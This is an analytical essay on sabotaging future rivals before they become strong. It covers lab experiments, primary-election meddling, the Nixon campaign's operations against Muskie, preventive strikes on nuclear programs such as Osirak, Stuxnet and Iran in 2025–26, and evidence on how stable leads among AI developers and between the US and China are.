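Some people will damage a stranger's results for no material reward, and any test of anticipatory sabotage has to account for this. Engel and Simon (2025), in *Sabotaging competitors, both real and illusory*, gave 560 people, most of them students, the tedious job of counting ones and zeros in tables. One group worked alone, and everyone else had an anonymous counterpart doing the same job. In half of the pairs, participants could pay to lengthen their counterpart's recorded time.

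Engel and Simon varied how much competition there was between the two:

- In one group, the faster person earned a bonus.
- In another, the faster person also earned a bonus, but neither knew how difficult the other's task was.
- In a third group, there was no bonus, but both people would learn each other's times.
- In the last group, there was no bonus and neither would ever learn how the other had done.

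Sabotage generally increased with the intensity of the competition. But even in the last group, almost a quarter of those who could sabotage their counterpart paid to do so. They could not have been retaliating or protecting themselves, because only one decision in each pair, chosen at random, took effect. Engel and Simon found the same behaviour in a second study that checked whether participants had understood the instructions.

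This is closer to spite than to sabotage, but it gives a rough idea of how much apparent sabotage might have no strategic purpose. Suppose 40 percent of semi-finalists in an experiment paid to weaken a player in the other semi-final. If 25 percent would have done so even when they could never meet that player, only the remaining 15 percentage points would be evidence of looking ahead. A convincing experiment would have to vary whether the two players could meet. None of the experiments described here gives players the choice of weakening someone in a separate match.

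Such an experiment would also need careful wording and attention to what participants believe about their opponents. Harbring and Irlenbusch found that people did less damage when the instructions called it "sabotage". In *Gender Differences in Sabotage*, Dato and Nieken attribute a large gap between men and women in sabotage to uncertainty about what the opponent would do, so expectations of being attacked seem to matter too. In Vandegrift and Yavas's *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments* (2010), participants chose sabotage less often when they kept the same opponent than when they got a new one each time, though not necessarily in smaller amounts. If meeting again restrains people, they might sabotage future rivals less than the models predict, at least when the victim will know who attacked her.

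### A strong opponent in the next round

Sabotaging a future rival requires thinking ahead to the next round, which professional tennis players seem to do. In *Selecting the Best?* (2014), Brown and Minor found that the stronger the opponent waiting in the next round, the less likely the favourite was to win the current match. Betting odds reflected this pattern, so bookmakers and bettors appear to have noticed it too.

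A strong next opponent matters more to the favourite because she has more to lose. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that winning the next match is worth 100. The favourite would have a 60 percent chance against a weak opponent and 30 percent against a strong one, while the underdog would have a 20 percent chance against the weak opponent and 10 percent against the strong one. A strong next opponent then lowers the value of winning today's match by 30 for the favourite and only 10 for the underdog, so the favourite's advantage in motivation shrinks.

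Brown and Minor's result is the kind of evidence that Groh and colleagues' basketball study lacked. It makes it more plausible that the second-best player in Amegashie and Runkel's tournament would make little effort to reach the final.

The tennis evidence fits another part of the model less well. In the model, the prospect of an easier final makes the strongest player less likely to win her semi-final, whereas in tennis an easier next round helps the favourite win the current match. If the tennis pattern is general, a favourite who weakens a future rival improves her chances in both rounds, and the model understates her reason to attack.

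But Brown and Minor observe who won, not how hard anyone tried, and their data include no sabotage. A player who holds back because the next opponent looks unbeatable is looking ahead, but that doesn't show that the player would sabotage that opponent.

### Helping a weak candidate in the other party's primary

American elections are structured almost like a four-player tournament. Each party holds a primary, and the winners meet in the general election. A candidate who has no serious opponent in her own primary can spend money on the other party's primary, which is the closest real-world match to indirect sabotage.

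The best-documented case is from Missouri in 2012. Claire McCaskill, a Democratic senator whom many observers expected to lose her seat, had no primary opponent, while three serious candidates were competing for the Republican nomination. In her memoir, *Plenty Ladylike* (2015), McCaskill says she wanted to face Todd Akin, a very conservative congressman, and that her campaign spent about $1.7 million on advertising to help him. The advertisements looked like attacks, but they called Akin too conservative, which her polling suggested would appeal to Republican primary voters.

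Akin won the primary with 36 percent of the vote, 6 points ahead of the next candidate, and McCaskill then beat him by 16 points. Between the two votes, Akin said in an interview that women rarely become pregnant from what he called "legitimate rape", and much of his party abandoned him. At least one poll taken after the primary but before the interview had him well ahead of McCaskill. She may have been right that he was prone to such mistakes, but she could easily have helped elect him.

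In Amegashie and Runkel's tournament, the strongest player sabotages others, while the second-strongest holds back when an upset would be too hard to arrange. McCaskill is closer to the second-strongest player, but an upset was easy to arrange in a three-way primary that the winner took with 36 percent.

In 2022 Democrats used the method on a much larger scale, often to help Republicans who denied that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. They spent around $50 million by press counts, most of it in the race for governor of Illinois. The table gives approximate figures for Missouri and five of the 2022 contests.

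| Contest | Republican the Democrats helped | Spending | Primary | General election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri, Senate, 2012 | Todd Akin | $1.7 million | Won by 6 points | Lost by 16 |
| Pennsylvania, governor, 2022 | Doug Mastriano | Under $1 million | Won by more than 20 | Lost by 15 |
| New Hampshire, Senate, 2022 | Don Bolduc | $3 million | Won by 1 | Lost by 9 |
| Michigan, 3rd House district, 2022 | John Gibbs | $0.4 million | Won by 4 | Lost by 13 |
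| Colorado, Senate, 2022 | Ron Hanks | $4 million | Lost by 9 | The winner, Joe O'Dea, lost by 15 |
| California, 22nd House district, 2022 | Chris Mathys | $0.1 million | Finished just behind David Valadao | Valadao won by 3 |

Every Republican in the table who received help and won the primary went on to lose. The money gained the Democrats a seat only if the advertising changed who won the primary and the Republican who lost the primary would have had a real chance of winning in November.

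Mastriano already led the polls before the advertisements ran, and they are very unlikely to explain his margin of victory. The money could more plausibly have decided the close primaries in New Hampshire and Michigan. In Michigan, though, new boundaries had already made the district considerably more Democratic, so Peter Meijer, the incumbent whom Gibbs defeated, might also have lost the general election. Colorado is a useful check because the attempt there failed, and the Democrats still won by 15 points against the opponent they had tried to avoid.

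The best estimate of how much a candidate gains from facing a weak opponent comes from Andrew Hall's *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (2015), which covers elections to the US House of Representatives from 1980 to 2010. Hall compared primaries in which an extreme candidate narrowly beat a moderate with primaries in which the extreme candidate narrowly lost. The outcome of a very close race is nearly a matter of luck, so the two groups of districts should otherwise be similar. Nominating the extremist reduced the party's share of the general election vote by 9 to 13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points.

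On those figures, meddling can be worth the money. If an advertising campaign raises the extremist's chance of the nomination by an assumed 20 percentage points, it raises the other party's chance of winning the seat by about 7 to 11 points. Hall estimated how nominating an extremist affects the general election, but not how far an opponent's advertising moves a primary.

The penalty may also have shrunk as voters have become more loyal to their parties. In *Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms*, Malzahn and Hall estimate it at only a few percentage points of the vote in that year's statewide races. If every lost vote went to the other side, a 3-point penalty would shift the margin by 6 points, less than the 9-point gap in New Hampshire or the 15-point gap in Pennsylvania. Most of the Democrats who meddled would probably have won anyway. The tactic is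 most useful in close contests, where helping the wrong candidate is also most dangerous.

The attacker can misjudge who is weak. In April 2015 Hillary Clinton's campaign prepared a memo, later published by WikiLeaks, that named Donald Trump among the Republican candidates the campaign wanted the press to take seriously because they would pull the party away from the centre. There is little reason to think the memo had much effect on the Republican primary, but the campaign got the kind of opponent it had wanted, and Clinton lost to him. Accounts of meddling that include only cases in which the chosen opponent lost make it seem safer than it is.

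### The Nixon campaign and Edmund Muskie

The record from 1972 is unusual because investigators obtained the attackers' own papers and testimony. Edmund Muskie, a senator from Maine, was the favourite for the Democratic nomination, and in 1971 some national polls had him ahead of President Richard Nixon. The Senate Watergate committee's final report of 1974 described how people working for Nixon spied on Muskie's campaign and tried to disrupt it. Nixon had only token opposition in his own party, so, like McCaskill, he could concentrate on the other party's primary.

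Two White House aides recruited Donald Segretti, a young lawyer, in 1971, and Nixon's personal lawyer paid him. Days before the Florida primary, Segretti's helpers sent a letter on Muskie's campaign stationery that accused two other Democratic candidates, Hubert Humphrey and Henry Jackson, of sexual misconduct. The letter could hurt all three men because it smeared Humphrey and Jackson, made Muskie look responsible for the smear, and gave the candidates' supporters a reason not to unite later. Segretti pleaded guilty to distributing illegal campaign literature and went to prison.

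A memo of April 1972 makes the intention unusually clear. In it, Nixon's speechwriter Patrick Buchanan and a colleague reported that they had achieved their main objective of stopping Muskie from sweeping the early primaries and uniting the Democrats behind him. Muskie had won New Hampshire by less than expected and come fourth in Florida. He stopped campaigning in the primaries in April, and the nomination went to George McGovern, whom Nixon beat in 49 of the 50 states.

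It is much less clear that sabotage was why Muskie lost. A second forgery, a letter printed in a New Hampshire newspaper, accused him of laughing at an insult to Americans of French-Canadian descent. A reporter said that a White House aide had admitted writing it, but the aide denied this, and nobody has established who wrote it. Muskie's campaign also had ordinary problems, including a cautious message and a rival with a stronger organisation and a firmer position against the Vietnam war. Buchanan told the committee that McGovern's people had won the nomination on their own. He had an interest in saying so, but the primary results don't prove him wrong.

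The Muskie case is therefore stronger evidence than the stories of Cuomo and Dean that people attack future rivals, because it has named attackers, payments and a stated purpose. It is no better as evidence that the attacks work. Nixon's side began more than a year before the general election, but Muskie was by then his party's front-runner and a clear threat in the polls. Akin's main rivals and Meijer were equally easy to identify. In each case the attacker acted before facing the rival but already knew who the rival was likely to be.

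## Have states attacked rivals' weapons programs before they matured?

States have attacked nuclear programs years before those programs could have produced a weapon. These attacks have been rare, mostly against much weaker countries, and have had mixed results. Nuclear programs still provide the best evidence on anticipatory sabotage between states, because historians can also study governments that seriously considered an attack and decided against it.

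### How often states attack

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, written before the recent attacks on Iran, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that had other causes, so the number is smaller under a definition that excludes these. In the Second World War, Allied bombers and saboteurs attacked a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's program. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites during the 1991 Gulf War.

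*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, counts only three attacks aimed specifically at a nuclear program: the attack in Norway, Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and its bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only the two Israeli raids as peacetime strikes. Because Israel carried out both, it is hard to tell whether they reflect how states in general behave or only how Israel does.

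The main statistical study also includes attacks that never took place. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the instances between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Three things made this more likely:

- the two countries had a history of violent conflict;
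- the country with the program was highly autocratic;
- the two countries had divergent foreign policy interests.

The estimate for past conflict is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues got the same figure in 2020 when they re-ran the original code on the original data, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications. Their replication makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not show whether the result would hold with a different choice of cases.

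Fuhrmann contrasts Iraq with Algeria, which may also have wanted nuclear weapons. Israel left Algeria's program alone, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states. Individual cases seem to conflict with this finding. Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials held back from bombing a Pakistani plant partly because they feared condemnation, and that American officials thought the consequences of attacking China and North Korea would be too severe.

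The findings may conflict partly because some analyses group attacks with serious plans to attack. If a government plans a strike and then drops it as too costly, these analyses still count it as willing to strike. Costs could then matter a great deal to the final decision without showing up in the results. There are also few attacks to analyse, so the tests could easily miss a real effect.

### Iraq, 1981

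Osirak (also spelled Osiraq) was a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful use. It had not started operating and was subject to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the Belfer Center brief, Iraq intended to gain experience at Osirak rather than make plutonium for bombs there. It would need that experience if it later acquired a more suitable reactor that was not subject to inspections.

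Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said after the raid that Iraq would have built several bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed. *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation* (Malin, 2009) quotes his explanation of the timing: "now, not later, because later may be too late".

Iranian jets bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980 but did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iran Watch's *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action* points out that Iraq was fighting Iran at the time and could do little to retaliate. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's reactor in 1991 but missed.

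The usual view is that the raid may have kept Iraq from getting a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts this, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes from new Iraqi sources that the attack triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq ran the program very inefficiently, but ten years later it was on the verge of being able to build a weapon.

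The raid delayed an Iraqi bomb if Saddam Hussein would soon have ordered a weapons program anyway. If he would otherwise have done little beyond research, the raid created the threat it was meant to remove. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence favours the second account. So does the testimony of Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, who said that Iraq had been "only dabbling" until the attack and then poured in resources for a decade. But Khadduri was speaking 25 years later about his own side's motives, so his testimony alone would not be conclusive.

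The fact that Iraq never built a bomb does not show that Israel's raid worked, because the program was still running when the Gulf War interrupted it. That war began because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

### Syria, 2007

Syria was still building a reactor at al-Kibar, in the east of the country, with North Korean help. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but much less confident that it was part of a weapons program.

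Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush declined, writing later in his memoir that the mission would have been easy for the air force, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel destroyed the reactor itself that September.

The raid had few repercussions. Few leaders condemned it, and Syria bulldozed the reactor's remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. No sign of a replacement has become public. This is probably the clearest success among the peacetime attacks, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made any nuclear program hard to continue.

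### Sabotage of Iranian enrichment, 2009–10

In 2009 and 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged machines at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs need about 90 percent. No government has officially admitted responsibility, but most analysts believe the United States and Israel were behind the attack. Rodman notes in a Times of Israel blog post that Stuxnet, unlike earlier attacks on nuclear programs, did its damage without bombs or missiles.

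Iran was then enriching uranium only to low levels. The attackers had good reason to be unsure of Iran's intentions, because American intelligence had concluded with high confidence in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003 while continuing to enrich.

Outside analysts estimated that the sabotage destroyed about a thousand machines. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The attack therefore seems to have delayed the program only slightly, but it did not start a war. For a government unsure whether a program is dangerous, a low-risk attack with a small effect may still be a better choice than a high-risk attack with a large effect.

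### Iran since June 2025

By June 2025 Iran was much closer to being able to make a bomb than Iraq or Syria had been when Israel attacked them. It had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report, quotes IAEA director general Rafael Grossi's warning that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Iran has always denied wanting to, and American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that they did not believe it was building a weapon. The attackers could therefore be sure of Iran's capability, but not that it had decided to build a bomb.

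Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting lasted 12 days. President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear program. In November, Iran's foreign minister said enrichment had stopped because of the damage to the plants.

The strikes also left inspectors knowing less about Iran's program. The day before the bombing started, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were about to visit it. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, relays a Reuters report that they still have not seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is. Iran suspended cooperation after the war and later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, but not the ones the attacks had hit.

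In February 2026, while the United States and Iran were holding talks, Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, claimed that Iran was probably a week away from having material for a bomb. Independent experts rejected this, according to The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme*. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and starting a much larger war. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* reports at least 8,000 deaths by November.

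The war had not ended by early December 2026. A ceasefire in June collapsed, according to Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials* (2026). CBS News' *Live Updates* for 4 December describes an American blockade of Iranian ports and continuing attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and quotes Trump as saying that new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

The bombing has clearly done physical damage to Iran's nuclear program. *МААЕ и Тръмп с разминавания за иранската ядрена програма* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, quotes Grossi as telling the UN Security Council in late October that the IAEA had seen no repair or rebuilding at the damaged sites since June 2025. But nobody outside Iran can say where the uranium enriched to 60 percent is. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes a 13 November report in which the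 IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Open Magazine's *US-Iran Talks Continue as JD Vance Pushes for a New Ceasefire* reports that the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the program.

Iran says inspections cannot restart under threat of attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. This could create a cycle in which attacks lead Iran to shut inspectors out, and the lack of inspections gives its enemies more reason to fear a hidden program and attack again. Debs and Monteiro's model leaves out this cycle because attacks in the model don't make later detection worse.

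Fuhrmann and Kreps judged in 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, mainly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war and Iran had spread out its facilities. The first reason no longer applied by 2025, because the two countries had fired missiles at each other in 2024. This fits the finding that past violence predicts attacks. However, Israel's 2024 strikes also damaged Iran's air defences, so an attack had become easier as well as more attractive.

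### Attacks that governments considered and dropped

China's program is the most important example, because China was a large country that many expected to become a major power. President John F. Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his officials discussed options including sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants and even using tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

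After Kennedy's death, American officials continued to study the question. They had little doubt that China would build a bomb, but they disagreed about how much harm it would do. A State Department paper of April 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack that would do serious political damage or carry high military risks. In September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack the country without provocation.

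China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964. American intelligence had thought a test before the end of the year unlikely, and had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but China used uranium. An attack based on that intelligence could have missed important plants. The United States began to repair its relations with China in the early 1970s, and China has never used a nuclear weapon. Waiting turned out better than Kennedy had feared, though this does not show that the risk was small.

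Fuhrmann's survey includes several other attacks that governments considered. The table adds some historical detail on what held each of them back.

| Possible attacker | Target | When | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force at the start of the war |
| Soviet Union | China, which already had the bomb | 1969 | The border crisis eased after talks |
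| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | The United States declined to help |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | Fear of condemnation; India called off one approved strike at the last minute |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | Fear of a costly war, then a deal on the program |

The deal with North Korea broke down, and the country tested a bomb in 2006. William Perry, the American defence secretary in 1994, later said that his government had been prepared to risk a war to stop the program.

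Governments often looked for a partner in an attack and failed to find one. Kennedy approached the Soviet Union, which later approached the United States. Israel asked Iran in 1977 to join it in attacking Iraq's program, and asked the United States to bomb Syria's reactor. India wanted a joint operation with Israel. Libya approached Iraq and the Soviet Union about striking Israel's reactor in revenge for the 1981 raid.

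These governments may have been free riding, as bystanders in a contest do, although some may simply have thought the threat was exaggerated. But Israel, which had the most to lose from an Iraqi or Syrian bomb, twice attacked alone.

### Do attacks delay a program?

Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied the results of sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, and found that some had made it harder for the target to build a weapon. The peacetime raids caused a modest delay. Wartime attacks had less effect, often because they missed or because the attacker did not know where the important sites were.

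The attacks that delayed a program came well before it was close to a weapon. This supports the assumption that early attacks work better than late ones. It also means that attacks are most effective when they are hardest to justify under international law and when the attacker is likely to know least about whether the program would ever have produced a bomb.

Part of the delay after an attack can come from other countries withdrawing their help, as France did from Iraq's nuclear program after the 1981 raid. A country that makes its own equipment and has trained its own scientists has less outside help to lose. Reuters' *Sneak Bombings, Murdering Scientists Delay but Not Stop Nuke Development* (2025) calls it a widely held view that attacks can slow a determined country but not stop it. Surviving scientists keep their knowledge even when bombs destroy their buildings.

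The Belfer Center brief suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. A country that has barely started may find rebuilding too expensive. One that is partway there may or may not rebuild, because rebuilding costs more but the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and may decide to build a bomb after all. The brief presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there have been too few attacks to test it properly.

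Iran will be an important test, since the brief said in 2011 that an attack might push it towards building a bomb. So far, there is no public evidence that Iran has decided to build one, but with inspectors shut out, this is only weak evidence that it has not.

A delay is also worth less if the attacker has to keep renewing it. Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute, expected Iran to rebuild in hidden or deeply buried sites after a strike, which might make further strikes necessary in the following months and years. The second attack on Iran came eight months after the first, although the IAEA had seen no rebuilding at the damaged sites. Any estimate of what an early attack requires should therefore include the attacks that may follow it.

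### Why past success may not carry over

Malin lists nine uses of force against nuclear programs up to 2007, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By his count, attackers destroyed their targets in six. That rate is weak evidence of how an attack on a stronger country would turn out.

Iraq was the target in six of the nine cases. It no longer had a weapons program in 2003, so the invasion that year belongs with the mistaken attacks in Debs and Monteiro's model. The list counts the 1981 raid as a success because it destroyed the reactor, but Malin cites the raid as one that may have increased Iraq's nuclear ambitions.

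Attackers also choose their targets. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility, so a single raid could do most of the damage. Suppose attacks work 80 percent of the time against five programs that each have one vital plant, but only 20 percent of the time against five others that have many sites. If governments attack only the first five, the historical success rate will be 80 percent, four times what an attacker should expect against the rest.

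The statistics give this account only limited support. Fuhrmann notes that in his study with Kreps, many measures of feasibility and cost did not predict attacks. The evidence for selection comes mainly from comparing cases, and that evidence is fairly strong. When the United States and its partners bombed Iraq's much larger program in 1991, they missed some sites because they did not know about them. In Iran, two campaigns by much stronger air forces have left the most important material unaccounted for.

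### Weaker countries, not future equals

None of the countries attacked in peacetime was about to match its attacker in overall strength. Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, argues that even a limited shift in power can provoke an attack if it crosses an important military threshold, most clearly the nuclear one. Iraq could have become much more dangerous to Israel without overtaking it. In this respect, the targets resemble the laggard in the three-player race more than the second-strongest player in the elimination tournament.

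Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the rising state starts out much weaker. It is not especially likely when a challenger approaches and passes its rival, the situation many scholars have considered the most dangerous. Schub argues that the initial balance of power affects both how certain a war's outcome is and how heavy the losses are. A strong state can be nearly sure of beating a weak one with few losses.

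Under Powell's condition for preventive war, the less a war would destroy, the smaller the shift in power needed to make it worthwhile. If fighting a near-equal would destroy 30 percent of what is at stake, the rival's chance of winning has to rise by about 43 percentage points for war to be worthwhile.

The Soviet Union is the clearest case of a future equal that nobody attacked, even though the United States was the only country with the bomb until 1949. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat.

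## Can a state tell early which AI program will become the strongest?

Since 2023 it has been easy to predict which country would have the most capable AI system a year later, but much harder to predict which company would. The lead has passed among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of them American. A government planning an early attack would also need to know whether any lead will last long enough to make its holder dominant, and there is little evidence so far about that.

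### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

Many of these changes took place within one company. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI led from August 2025 to the end of June 2026, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. The lead moved between companies more over longer periods. OpenAI led at the end of June 2023, Anthropic a year later, and OpenAI again in 2025 and 2026. So the leading company was still ahead a year later in one case out of three, which is a very small sample.

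Even the 2026 result is close to a tie. ProPakistani, a news site, reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In a later Epoch table, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.3 to 161.0, probably because Epoch recalculates old scores when it adds tests and models. Both scores have margins of error of several points. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

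Companies outside the leading group can also catch up quickly. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored about 11 points below the leading model, and a year later its Muse Spark scored about 3 points below the leader. Epoch AI estimates that the top score rises by about 14 points a year, so Meta had cut its lag from roughly ten months to three. By September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a separate index, ranked Meta third among AI companies. A government choosing targets from the April 2025 scores would probably have left Meta out.

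### How far behind China is

Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch measures the lag by estimating how long ago American models had reached the score of the best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month lag ran from GPT-4's release to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it.

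The newest estimate, from an Epoch report, is similar. It puts GLM 5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (late November 2026).

Government testers have found gaps of about the same size. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures only cyber capabilities. It found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The study compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, but this is close to a national comparison because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The American government's testing center, CAISI,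 tested five fields and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

Some of the variation comes from the method. As the blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out, companies release models only every few weeks or months, so two models rarely have the same score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, scores 149.7 on Epoch's index, and its lag depends on the comparison:

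- GPT-5, which has almost the same score, came out eight and a half months earlier.
- Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to beat it by more than a point, came out five months earlier.
- GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader at the time, scores 11.6 points more, which is ten months of progress at the usual rate. Two days earlier, before GPT-5.5 Pro was out, the same calculation would have given seven months.

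Press coverage varied more than the measurements did. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (April 2026) reported a 2.7 percent gap in Stanford University's AI Index. A small percentage gap can still mean a long lag. GPT-5.5 scores less than 6 percent higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, but it came out more than eight months later.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Six days later UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models on cyber capabilities. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg Businessweek comparison from October, still described China as closing the gap quickly and leading on some indicators. By late November Tom's Hardware was reporting that the gap might grow to nine months.

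### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A month earlier, the most advanced AI companies had all been American and most people had never heard of DeepSeek, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, says that R1 "surprised the world". DeepSeek claimed that training cost about $6 million, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The $6 million covered only the final training run of an underlying model, not the earlier research.

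After R1's release, many observers concluded that China had caught up. 80,000 Hours calls this half right, because Chinese models were still about six months behind almost two years later. On Epoch's scores, R1 fell between the leading American models released in September and December 2024, which put it about four months behind. The gap had been 14 months in May 2024, so observers were right to revise their estimates substantially, but those who concluded that China had caught up went too far.

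DeepSeek had publicly previewed R1 in November 2024 and published the underlying model in December. An attentive analyst could have had about two months' warning, which is little time to plan an attack.

The surprise also had a lasting effect on how people interpret later evidence. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many Americans see China as catching up even when tests consistently show it behind, because they suspect it has an advantage that the tests miss. A government that thinks this way could attack a program that was never going to overtake it.

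### Signs that outsiders can see

Chips are probably the best guide to which country will lead. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the top Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that this advantage alone should put America about 13 months ahead, roughly twice the actual gap. IFP attributes the smaller actual gap to distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

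Chips are a much poorer guide to which company will lead. Epoch roughly estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 3 points higher. R1 scored about the same as xAI's Grok 3 with roughly one-ninetieth of the estimated computing power. Chips are also hard to count when companies rent them abroad. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases since the United States tightened its rules on such rentals, which suggests that Chinese companies had relied on rented chips.

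Data centers give earlier warning than most other signs because they take a long time to build. They are also hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the largest give off too much heat to build underground easily. But a data center training a new model looks much the same from outside as one serving customers with an old model.

Electric power limits how many chips a country can run, so a shortage would be a sign that its AI program will struggle, but a surplus is a much weaker sign that it will succeed. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is still behind in AI, largely because it lacks chips. Qian warns against mistaking such resources for useful capabilities.

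Published models are the best evidence of who is ahead now, but rankings can go out of date within weeks. Developers' own figures may also be too favourable. CAISI's private tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave worse results than DeepSeek's technical report suggested.

A follower can also look stronger than it would be alone because it learns from a leader's published model. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American ones. If so, an attack that stopped the American leaders would also slow the Chinese programs that learn from them, but in the contest models, weakening one player helps all the others. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defenses have reduced the amount of data collected by distillers, who train their models on the outputs of other models, by 90 to 99 percent. It expects distillers to find ways around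 these defenses.

The quality of an AI program's staff affects its strength over several years. According to 80,000 Hours, China educated most of the leading AI researchers as undergraduates, and a growing number now stay to work there. Hiring can also precede a company's recovery, as it did at Meta, which assembled a new research group in the summer of 2025. But researchers can change employers and take what they know with them.

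### Signs that outsiders cannot see

Better algorithms let a company do more with the same chips, so a secret breakthrough could change the ranking without any new construction. DeepSeek's R1 showed how much efficiency can matter. But ChinaTalk sees little reason to expect companies with few chips to find such improvements faster, since those with more chips can run more experiments. New methods also spread between companies, so this kind of advantage is hard to keep.

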